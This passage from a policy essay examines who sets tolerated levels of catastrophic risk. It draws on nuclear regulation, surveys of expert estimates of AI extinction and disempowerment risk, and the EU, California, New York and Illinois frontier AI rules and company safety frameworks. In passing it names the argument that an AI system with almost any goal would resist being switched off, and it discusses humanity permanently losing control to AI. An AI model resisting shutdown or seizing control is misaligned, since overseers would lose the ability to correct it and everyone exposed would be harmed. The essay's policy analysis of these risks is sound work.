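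The clearest change came from the inquiry into another proposed station, Hinkley Point C. The inspector, Michael Barnes, concluded that the station should not expose any member of the public to a risk above 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as its benchmark for new nuclear stations, though it also noted that new stations could broadly achieve this. HSE rejected Barnes's proposed average limit of 1 in 5,000 for workers because the average would depend on which workers an operator counted.

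Members of the public could object, and a public inquiry tightened one important number, but officials and experts chose the rest. This falls well short of Layfield's recommendation, though there was more democratic control than the consultation alone suggests. An elected minister approved Sizewell B after a two-year public inquiry, and the Commission included representatives of workers, employers, local authorities and the public. HSE also said that Parliament and the public, not regulators, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks.

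### The American safety goals

In the United States, Congress required nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" but left the regulator to decide what that meant. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) state its safety objectives more clearly. The NRC's history calls setting such criteria a "predominantly social and political task", yet the agency's technical advisory committee wrote the first draft in 1980. In 1981 the NRC held two workshops with participants from industry, universities and public interest groups. It asked for public comments on a proposal in 1982 and adopted the final goals in 1986.

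Under the goals, an average person's risk of prompt death from an accident at a nearby reactor should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer about 2 in 1,000, so the goals worked out at roughly 1 in 2 million a year for accidents and 1 in 500,000 for cancer.

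These numbers are far below the British maximum of 1 in 10,000 and close to the level that HSE called broadly acceptable. But the NRC's numbers were goals, and a plant could miss them without breaking a rule. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, notes that the 1986 policy influenced regulatory decisions but was not a regulation.

In 1981 Starr, by then at the Electric Power Research Institute, had proposed a much looser upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 a year, equal to the normal risks of daily life, with a design target of 1 in 100 million. The upper bound made no allowance for nuclear risk being involuntary.

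Tying the limit to other risks has the odd result that the goal would allow more deaths from reactors if more people died in car crashes. It also doesn't establish consent, since nobody agreed to the existing risk of cancer. The best defence is that people could hardly object to such a small addition to the dangers they already face. This is persuasive for a single plant that provides useful electricity, but less so if many industries each claim their own 0.1 percent.

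### Foreigners and future people

A national vote can't authorise a risk on behalf of people who can't vote in it. HSE's calculations left out French reactors, although an accident at some of them could affect southern Britain. HSE wrote that this risk in effect "exists and is accepted", but British voters had no say in where France built its reactors.

Most people exposed to a global catastrophic risk live outside the country that permits it. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so if Congress approved a risk of human extinction, about 96 percent of the potential victims would have had no vote. A developer that accepts the risk for everyone has an even weaker claim to their consent. Seger and colleagues note that existing democratic institutions work only for decisions whose effects stay within democratic societies, and suggest that a representative sample of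 the world's population could deliberate instead. Such a group could tell governments what informed people in many countries would tolerate, but the rest of the world wouldn't have elected its members. A treaty would have more authority, though a government that its citizens can't remove has a poor claim to consent for them.

Future people can't take part, but regulators can still protect them. HSE says that Britain's nuclear policy has always been to protect people in the foreseeable future at least as well as people today, and that regulators considered it inappropriate to discount future deaths.

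A government could refuse to expose foreigners to any risk it wouldn't allow at home. This rule would constrain where it could build a reactor near a border. But the rule is too easy to satisfy for extinction risk, because citizens and foreigners would face the same danger. A fairer test would also compare the benefits. Americans might accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for much higher incomes, while people in a country that gained little would have good reason to refuse.

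Equal protection also works better for some future people than for others. If humans permanently lost control to AI, later generations might still exist, and they could reasonably complain that their ancestors had gambled away their freedom. If humanity died out, those generations would never exist, and it's unclear whether equal protection could apply to them.

Because of these gaps, a national electorate has a stronger claim to refuse a global risk than to accept one. Refusal could also hurt foreigners, for example by delaying a medicine that AI would have helped to discover, but a later electorate could reverse the refusal. The gaps don't justify returning the decision to experts, who have no more authority from foreigners or future people than a parliament does.

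## When the experts disagree by orders of magnitude

A legislature that sets a threshold for catastrophic AI risk needs an estimate of that risk to compare with the threshold. Experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more, so someone has to choose among them or combine them.

### How far apart the estimates are

The most recent detailed figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting short-term events). For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated, under different scenarios, the likelihood of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers.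 In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one.

Medians don't show how far individual experts differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an earlier paper on the project, attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts. Some researchers outside the panel give very high figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of human extinction at about 50 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

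*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the best-known survey to ask AI researchers for probability estimates of AI risk. In October 2023, it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

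The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), an older source, had 169 superforecasters and experts debate and forecast long-term risks. It ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, notes that estimates of extinction from AI varied more among the AI experts than among the superforecasters or the specialists in other risks. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* is at the alarmed end. It reports the views of 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk.

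| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
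| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Their answers can't replace a risk estimate, since they also reflect how much risk the researchers would tolerate.

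Some of the disagreement comes from how the surveys define a catastrophe. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The median LEAP expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. But the 272 experts could count a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so a single cyberattack could qualify, while LEAP's definition requires about 800 million deaths.

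Small changes in wording matter too. The 2023 survey used several versions of its extinction question. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey by the group that ran it, points out that the versions got similar answers, with medians of 5 percent except for one of 10 percent. The 10 percent version was about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control AI. This is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different researchers answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the result suggests many didn't have a settled number in mind.

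*A major flaw* (2025), a critique of LEAP's question wording, describes a more extreme case from a survey of the public. The median estimate of existential risk was 5 percent with one question format and about 1 in 15 million when the question asked for odds and gave different examples of probabilities. Question format probably affects experts less, but it would be surprising if it had no effect on them.

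The choice of respondents also affects the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported concerns that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, although worried people within each group may still have been more eager to answer. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers more open questions about their concerns. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that they mostly aren't. The two surveys may not conflict, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still talk about misinformation when asked about AI's dangers.

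### What happened when the two sides argued

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposed views to find out whether people disagree because they haven't understood each other, and reported the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The "concerned" participants were all experts in relevant fields, and the "sceptical" ones were mainly superforecasters. They spent 25 to 100 hours each on the project and answered the same questions, and each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

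Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, a difference of about 170 times.

The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, such as by causing a large fall in population or extremely low wellbeing. The sceptics put the chance at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon things could go badly wrong and whether humanity would survive, not about whether powerful AI is dangerous at all. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. But it's good evidence that more discussion won't necessarily bring the estimates together.

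### Combining the estimates

Suppose three experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent, 5 percent and 50 percent. Their mean is about 18 percent. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds:

- Convert each probability to odds. These are 1 to 999, 1 to 19 and 1 to 1, or about 0.001, 0.053 and 1.
- Multiply the three numbers and take the cube root, which gives about 0.0375.
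- Convert back to a probability by dividing 0.0375 by 1.0375, which gives about 3.6 percent.

The mean and the geometric mean differ by a factor of five, and which is better depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the three has the right picture of AI and the regulator has no idea which, the mean is correct, because there is a one in three chance that the risk is 50 percent, and that alone adds almost 17 percentage points. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are interpreting the same evidence and each is off by a random factor, because an estimate that is ten times too high then cancels one that is ten times too low.

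A single expert can dominate either result. If the most sceptical expert lowers their estimate from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent, the mean is still about 18 percent but the geometric mean falls to 0.8 percent. If that expert says the risk is zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others say. The most alarmed expert has similar power over the mean, which would still be 17 percent if the other two both said zero.

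Both methods also fail when experts have separate evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 1 percent, and two experts each do a different experiment that raises their own estimate to 5 percent. Someone who knew both results should believe the risk is about 22 percent, but any average of the two estimates is 5 percent. Before combining estimates, a regulator would need to know how much the experts' evidence overlaps.

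The regulator could act on the most worrying estimate instead of averaging, since a later government can reverse a refusal but not an extinction. But the highest estimate in a group can only rise as the group grows. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports individual estimates from effectively zero to near certainty, so a regulator who consulted enough people would always act on near certainty. This rule would also reward exaggeration. Using a high percentile, such as the estimate that 90 percent of experts fall below, would reduce both problems, but the result would still depend on who was in the group.

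### When the disagreement matters

Sometimes the regulator doesn't have to settle the disagreement. If the threshold is one in a million, even the most sceptical of the three experts gives an estimate 1,000 times the threshold, so the regulator should refuse permission whichever expert is right. The disagreement affects the decision only if the threshold lies within the range of estimates. With a threshold of 1 percent, the regulator would permit the technology if it relied on the sceptic's estimate and refuse if it relied on either of the others. With a threshold of 10 percent, it would refuse if it used the arithmetic mean of the estimates but give permission if it used the geometric mean.

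Estimates of AI risk often exceed the limits that regulators use for other technologies. The median LEAP expert's estimate of 0.08 percent by 2030, which assumes slow AI progress, is about 1 in 6,000 a year. That is nearly 20 times the upper limit that Britain's nuclear regulator uses for accidents causing 100 or more deaths. The XPT superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly, which is 50 times a threshold of one in a million a year.

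But the result depends on the period and on what the regulator is licensing. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the same superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001 percent, or one in a million. For a permit that expired in 2030, the threshold would be at the bottom of the range of estimates. These estimates also cover all AI development. If 100 models a year shared the superforecasters' 1 in 20,000 risk equally, each would carry a risk of 1 in 2 million, and a regulator who assessed them one at a time could approve them all.

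A legislature might also decide that a threshold of one in a million is too strict because AI could bring very large benefits. Once it weighs those benefits against the risk, the size of the risk estimate matters again, because many people would accept a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe for benefits that wouldn't persuade them to accept a 50 percent risk.

### Goldman's tests

When the disagreement does matter, the regulator could try to identify the best-qualified expert. This is difficult for anyone who isn't an expert already. The philosopher Alvin Goldman addressed the problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts:

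- the arguments they make for their own views and against their rivals'
- how many other experts agree with them
- what other people who can judge their expertise think of them, including the bodies that award qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice often can't check the premises of a technical argument, but can notice whether an expert answers objections or avoids them. This test doesn't help a novice choose between the two sides of the AI debate in the 2024 study, because the participants could explain each other's positions.

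A persuasive talk can also mislead its audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* recorded the audience's estimates of the risk before and after a Harvard talk on the case that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the newcomers may have been responding partly to having just heard one side argued well.

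Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says, so their agreement adds nothing, much as in an availability cascade. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* similarly complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, then told them to read memos by central figures in that cluster before polling them. If so, the 59 answers count as far fewer than 59 independent estimates. Superforecasters may also share an error, because they tend to start from how often similar events have happened, and humans have never gone extinct or built a machine more intelligent than themselves.

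It is hard to choose among experts by their qualifications because AI risk involves several kinds of expertise. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly published machine-learning researchers, and about 10 percent replied. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts, such as the argument that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, but it may also be that they never learned the concepts because they weren't convinced by the field, since people seldom learn the vocabulary of a field they find unconvincing. Knowledge of safety concepts is relevant to judging AI risk, but making it the only qualification would favor people who already take the risk seriously.

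Some estimates call for caution because of the experts' interests, but a financial stake doesn't show which way an estimate is wrong or by how much.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the XPT participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both did much better than educated members of the public, although both underestimated AI progress. These results are a good reason to prefer either group's forecasts to a layperson's guess, but they don't help the regulator choose between 0.38 percent and 3 percent.

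Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would hardly help a regulator decide which group is right. Suppose the regulator thinks the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent by 2100 and the concerned group's 20 percent are equally likely to be correct, and that each group thinks the risk is spread evenly over the years. Ten years without a catastrophe should raise the regulator's confidence in the sceptics from 50 percent to only about 51 percent.

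### Choosing experts as a policy choice

Goldman's tests can exclude people who have no relevant knowledge or who only repeat someone else's estimate, but they leave several groups with a reasonable claim to be the experts. National security specialists may also have a claim, since they know about the states and criminals who might misuse AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AI systems with roughly human-level general abilities within a few years.

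If the threshold were a 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100, a regulator who consulted the XPT superforecasters would permit AI development, and one who consulted the XPT's AI experts would forbid it. Both could say they had followed the experts. Whoever chose the panel would in practice decide how much risk to permit, even if a legislature had set the threshold.

Some critics think governments should avoid this problem by ignoring such estimates. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) discusses an article in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. Cotra disagrees with them about the risk but has some sympathy for their position, because scientific norms such as peer review help people with different starting assumptions agree on facts. Science can be slow, however. Cotra notes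 that Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, 94 years before the first report of the UN's climate panel. A government that waits for similar agreement on AI permits a risk of unknown size in the meantime.

A stronger reply is that experts can be tested on their forecasts of near-term events. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10 percent chance that AI will be able to run a research project without human help by 2028, and a more worried expert gives 60 percent. If it happens, a regulator who had trusted them equally should favour the worried expert by 6 to 1. That outcome would be far more informative than ten years without a catastrophe. LEAP collects many such forecasts, and some have already been tested. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted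 a benchmark score for 2030 that AI reached soon after the survey closed. Forecasters don't always err in the same direction, though. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue.

These records can narrow the choice considerably on how fast AI is improving. If the world in 2030 resembles LEAP's rapid scenario, a regulator can stop using estimates that assume slow progress, which for the median expert means moving from 2 percent to 10 percent. The records are less useful on whether very capable AI would turn against people or whether society could contain it, because someone who predicts AI progress well could still be badly wrong about its dangers. Participants in the 2024 study looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their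 minds about extinction. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups.

Someone will therefore probably still have to choose between groups, and whoever does should be answerable to the people exposed to the risk. Developers shouldn't choose the experts who decide whether they may release their own products. If experts make the choice, someone still has to decide which experts. A regulator knows more about the candidates than most legislators do, but if it picks the panel after seeing the estimates, it can choose members whose estimates support the decision it wants.

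An elected legislature has the best claim to set the rules for using expert estimates, such as which kinds of expertise to include, how much weight to give forecasting records and how to combine the estimates. Legislators can do this without judging the technical arguments. They can ask whether the members of a panel formed their views separately, and decide whether they would rather risk trusting an overconfident sceptic or an overconfident pessimist. They should settle the rules before anyone reports an estimate, and the regulator should publish every group's estimate, including those it didn't use.

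## Who sets the tolerated level of risk from frontier AI today

Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate catastrophic AI risk, but they haven't decided how much of it to tolerate. The EU, California and New York leave that decision mostly to each frontier developer. They ask the developer to explain how it decides and to manage its risks accordingly.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

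The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. These companies must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The Act doesn't state how much risk may remain after mitigation.

Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The Code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* points out that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A company that signs it agrees to "describe and justify" how it will determine whether the risks from its models are acceptable. The full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out roughly this process:

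- The company divides each risk into measurable tiers, which it defines mainly by what a model can do.
- It estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate".
- It compares the results with its own acceptance criteria, leaving a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to reveal everything the model can do.
- It proceeds only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards or hold the model back, then assess the risks again.

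These steps could take a lot of work, but the company chooses the standard its model has to meet. If one company accepted a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a million deaths and another accepted only 1 in a million, no figure in the Code would show either to be wrong.

The main outside check is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. A company must give it the unredacted framework and, before releasing a model, a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, for example by recalling a model. If officials rejected a justification because the remaining risk was too high, they would in effect be setting a limit case by case.

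They may not have the staff to do this often. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter urged it to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there had the job of tracking frontier AI development.

The Code gives ordinary people a small role. It lists interviews with laypeople, surveys and community consultations as methods a company may use to learn about a model's effects, but not as ways of deciding which risks are acceptable. A company must describe "whether" input from outsiders, including governments, influences its decision to proceed, so it can comply by explaining that such input has no influence.

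### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers*. The framework must include the company's thresholds for judging whether a model is "capable of posing a catastrophic risk".

The law does define catastrophic risk. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that California and New York both use the term for a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to certain harms, including the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The definition gives a severity but no maximum probability. A 1 in 10 chance of such a disaster is surely material, but it's unclear whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is. The definition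 also doesn't set a limit, because developers must explain how they handle catastrophic risk, not keep it below a stated level.

A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives it a reason to keep the framework vague. Anyone with the test results can tell whether a company has broken a promise to withdraw a model whenever outsiders bypass the safeguards in more than 1 percent of attempts, but almost nobody can tell whether it has broken a promise to take "appropriate" action. Publication still has some value, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and critics can then object.

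SB 53 also provides for an annual review, but the review concerns which companies the law covers, not how much risk they may take. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer after considering input from academics, industry and others.

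New York came closer to an outside standard. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Unreasonable" is vague, but a court would have decided what it meant. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports the governor's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

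The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law into line with California's, which has no such ban. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new central duty as publishing a framework on how the developer handles "catastrophic risk" thresholds. New York therefore seems to have replaced a vague public standard with thresholds that companies write themselves. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department might use this power to demand more precise thresholds, but the duty to publish a framework doesn't specify what level of risk the department should aim for.

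In July 2026, Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors could find that a company had broken its own promises, but they would have more difficulty finding that it had tolerated too much risk unless someone other than the company had specified a limit.

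### Company safety frameworks

These laws rely on the companies' own frameworks. The best evidence of what those frameworks contain is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by the non-profit SaferAI. It scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

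Most of the frameworks rely on capability thresholds. One of OpenAI's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if, for several months, it makes it possible to achieve improvements as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. Outsiders with enough data could check whether a model had crossed this threshold, but they couldn't work out what chance of disaster OpenAI was prepared to accept on either side of it.

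Some companies state how severe a harm must be to count. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse of its models, xAI specifies more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A full statement of risk tolerance would also give a probability, as in SaferAI's example of less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. None of the 12 companies had published such a statement. A company that rules out "severe harm" without giving a probability could be accepting a 1 in 100 chance each year of 5,000 deaths (50 expected deaths per year) or a 1 in 10 million chance (0.0005 expected deaths per year).

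One criterion was whether companies consult the public or seek guidance from regulators on the level of risk they accept. Eleven companies scored 0 percent and Google DeepMind scored 10 percent. Even that score is generous, because the company earned it for mentioning high-quality research and information from industry forums, which involve neither the public nor a regulator. All 12 companies scored 0 percent on justifying departures from the risk levels that other industries tolerate.

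The decision therefore usually rests with a few executives. OpenAI's framework makes the company's leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", although the board can reverse them. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI assessed, the chief executive and one other senior officer made these decisions.

The overall scores call for some caution because SaferAI measured the companies against an ideal that its own researchers had helped to develop, and it had contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. It also assessed documents, not behaviour, so a company that consulted people without writing this down would score zero on consultation. The finding on consultation depends less on SaferAI's judgement than the overall scores do, because it is based mostly on the documents not mentioning any consultation.

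Companies can also change their frameworks, and several changes have made their commitments weaker or less precise. In August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several promises. An earlier Google DeepMind framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but the next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In February 2026, after SaferAI had finished scoring, Anthropic issued a new policy that dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, which helps outsiders judge the change, but the people exposed to the risk had no say in it.

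### Who experts think should decide

Few experts seem to favour leaving the decision to companies. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 who should set thresholds for AI and who should provide input. They answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Proposal | Average answer |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
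| AI companies alone for now, but eventually governments | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Academic and research institutions should give input | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations should give input | 1.28 |
| Intergovernmental organisations should give input | 1.19 |
| AI companies should give input | 1.12 |
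| The people most affected should give input | 1.04 |
| The public should give input | 0.66 |

The statement supporting company control was the least popular of the 98 in the survey, and respondents strongly agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay under a threshold (1.44).

The lower score for the public is harder to interpret. Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to a network of experts who advise the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on AI policy. The other 111 were AI researchers, mostly from leading universities and companies. Academics made up 26 percent of the respondents who gave their sector, the largest group, so some respondents were rating the value of their own advice. Schuett and colleagues also held a consultation that anyone could join, but only 45 people took part, and they can't represent the general public.

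The questions also combined several kinds of threshold. Some respondents worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. This is a good reason not to ask the public which test results show that a model could help build a weapon, but a much weaker reason not to ask what chance of a million deaths would be worth the benefits. A respondent who would consult the public only on the second question might reasonably have given a lukewarm answer.

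Respondents were also keener to hear from "the people most affected" than from the public. Human extinction would affect everyone, so respondents were probably thinking of harms that fall on particular groups, such as discrimination. The survey is therefore good evidence that experts don't want companies to decide alone, but it provides little evidence of how much influence they think citizens should have over catastrophic risk.

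### Tying acceptability to the "state of the art"

A legislature can also avoid choosing a level of risk by telling companies to do as well as anyone currently can. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argues that this hands a public choice to industry. The paper is about a draft of the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, not about general-purpose models. The draft required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible" while taking account of the "state of the art".

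Their argument starts from the fact that a company can always add one more safeguard, so it has to stop somewhere. If the law doesn't let it consider cost, it needs another reason to stop, and meeting the state of the art provides one. "State of the art" tends to mean good industry practice, which the largest companies do most to shape. Standards bodies then write that practice into technical documents. Their members come mainly from industry and have little experience of weighing people's rights against each other.

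Fraser and Bello y Villarino support this with the history of medical device regulation. In 2010, the Commission objected to a safety standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of reducing a risk. A later version excluded economic considerations, but manufacturers still considered costs, and some consultants advised them to put their economic analysis in a separate document. Manufacturers could also use evidence that they had followed the state of the art to show that they had reduced risks as far as possible.

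Industry practice can also change for commercial reasons. In January 2023, the New York Times reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take with AI, because it feared losing ground to OpenAI. If other companies had been using Google's practice as their benchmark, the acceptable level of risk would have changed too.

The argument also applies to catastrophic risk. Suppose the best available safeguards cut a model's chance of causing a disaster from 10 percent to 2 percent. A company that adopts them has matched the state of the art, but nobody has decided that 2 percent is acceptable. The state of the art is a good minimum standard for effort, and it rises as safety research improves. But meeting it doesn't show that the remaining risk is low enough.

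Fraser and Bello y Villarino would rather have companies reduce risks until further measures would be grossly disproportionate, as Britain's nuclear operators must. Companies would get guidance from a regulator and input from the people affected. They concede that this leaves room for disagreement and that companies would be tempted to choose the less expensive option when in doubt. The final Act requires companies to reduce the risks of high-risk systems "as far as technically feasible", which is closer to the Parliament's wording than to the Commission's. Standards bodies still write much of the detail.

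The newer rules for frontier models share some of these features. Companies that sign the EU Code promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, and SB 53 requires companies to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". In the Code, "state-of-the-art" mostly applies to how a company tests and manages risk, and the company must separately justify the risk that remains. This is an improvement on the draft that Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised. But industry still heavily influences the methods, and each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk.

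### The case for delegation

The best reasons for leaving so much to companies and standards bodies are their speed and knowledge. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 53 records the argument that rules have to keep pace with the technology. Europe's experience supports this argument. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Code's safety chapter was written on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, but by July 2025 its drafters were citing estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

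Companies also know more than legislators about what their models can do and which safeguards work. The experts in the 2024 survey agreed that it was still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13). A parliament that wrote today's best guess into law could force companies to keep using a method after finding a better one.

These are strong reasons to delegate tests and safeguards, which change with the technology, but weaker reasons to delegate the tolerated level of risk. The number of computing operations was only a rough proxy for danger, and it became outdated as companies trained larger models. A limit on the probability of killing a million people wouldn't become outdated for that reason. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures has stayed in use since the 1960s, despite major changes in aircraft. A company's knowledge of its model also doesn't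 determine how much danger other people should accept. Governments could set the level and let companies work out how to meet it, much as Britain does with nuclear power.

A more serious objection is that nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to enforce a numerical limit. The surveyed experts agreed that reliable methods are lacking (1.23). Without such methods, a company facing a limit of 1 in 10,000 might simply produce an estimate of 1 in 11,000. On average, the experts were neutral about automatically blocking a model that exceeds a risk threshold (0.00).

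A stated level could still guide the choice of capability thresholds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), reporting on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, recommended numerical tiers that link dangerous capabilities to expected harm, with systematic qualitative analysis where numbers aren't possible. A regulator could then ask a company to explain why a model below the company's capability threshold would also pose less risk than the public limit allows. The lack of good estimates is equally a problem for the present arrangement, because a company that can't estimate a risk well enough to compare it with a legislature's limit can't show that the risk is acceptable by its own criteria either.

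## Developers' appetite for risk and whether it can bind everyone else

The law mostly lets frontier developers decide how much catastrophic risk to tolerate, so everyone's exposure depends on how much risk those companies are willing to take. Several of their leaders have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more and have kept building.

### What developers have said about the danger

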